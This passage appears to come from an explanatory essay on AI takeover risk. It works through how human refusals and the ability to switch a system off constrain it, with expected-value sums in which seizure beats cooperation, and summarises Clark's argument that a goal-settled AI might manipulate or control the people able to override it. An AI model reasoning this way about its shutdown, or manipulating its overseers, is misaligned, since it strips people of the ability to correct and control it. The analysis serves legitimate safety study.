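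Even workers who know the purpose have to compete with others who may accept it. Suppose that 90% of suitable workers would refuse a certain job and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of n workers accepts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each worker independently has a 90% chance of refusing a task, the chance that at least one accepts is 95% with 29 workers, the median number of applications that Mehta and Deshkumar found for postings on RentAHuman. With only three workers, it is 27%. Refusals are therefore much more likely to block a task that few people have the skill to do, such as adjusting a particular chip-making machine. If each worker has a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one of 29 accepts falls to 25%, so strong professional norms would help even when many workers are available.

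Workers who refuse together have more leverage, but each of them loses pay, and anyone who breaks the strike can earn more than usual. The workers may also depend on the system. If it ran their hospital's records and their bank, stopping its power supply would hurt them too. A strike fund would help with the lost wages, and keeping essential services on separate systems would reduce the harm from switching one off.

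### The same people can switch it off

A technician who can replace a failed chip can also unplug the machine. A system that needs people near its hardware therefore depends on people who are well placed to stop it, which gives it a reason to replace them even if doing so saves nothing on wages.

Clark (2026) generalises the point in *The Veto Variable*. If people can override a system, there is always some chance that they will, which lowers how much of its goal the system can expect to achieve. This holds for almost any goal, provided the system regards the goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. In the earlier example, a 20% chance that people will switch the system off while it cooperates lowers the value of cooperation from 80 to 64. Seizure with machines that produce 95 and a 30% risk of failure is worth 66.5, so it is now the better option, assuming that success removes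 the threat of shutdown. With machines that produce only 30 and a 10% risk of failure, the chance of being switched off would have to exceed about 66% before seizure became the better option.

Clark lists several ways a system could lower this chance without attacking people, including obeying them, becoming indispensable to them and influencing their decisions. Obedience may be the easiest, since people have little reason to switch off a system that does good work. The threat of shutdown can therefore make a system behave well, but it can also lead the system to manipulate the people who can shut it down.

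Clark argues that even a system that cared about human welfare might do this. It would have no reason to kill everyone, since that would defeat its goal. But suppose it values the welfare of 8 billion people equally and 1,000 of them can override it. If controlling those 1,000 harmed nobody else, the harm would count for at most one eight-millionth of the total, and the system might expect to do far more good without interference. The calculation leaves out any value the system places on honesty or on people governing themselves.

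It also leaves out the possibility that the people who can switch the system off are right to do so. A system that is unsure what its goal should be, or that expects to make mistakes in pursuing it, can benefit from letting people stop it. Clark accepts that such a system would prefer to defer to them, as long as their judgement is good enough. It would then need people to notice its mistakes, and better robots wouldn't remove that need. Clark says it is contested how many real systems would instead treat their goals as settled.
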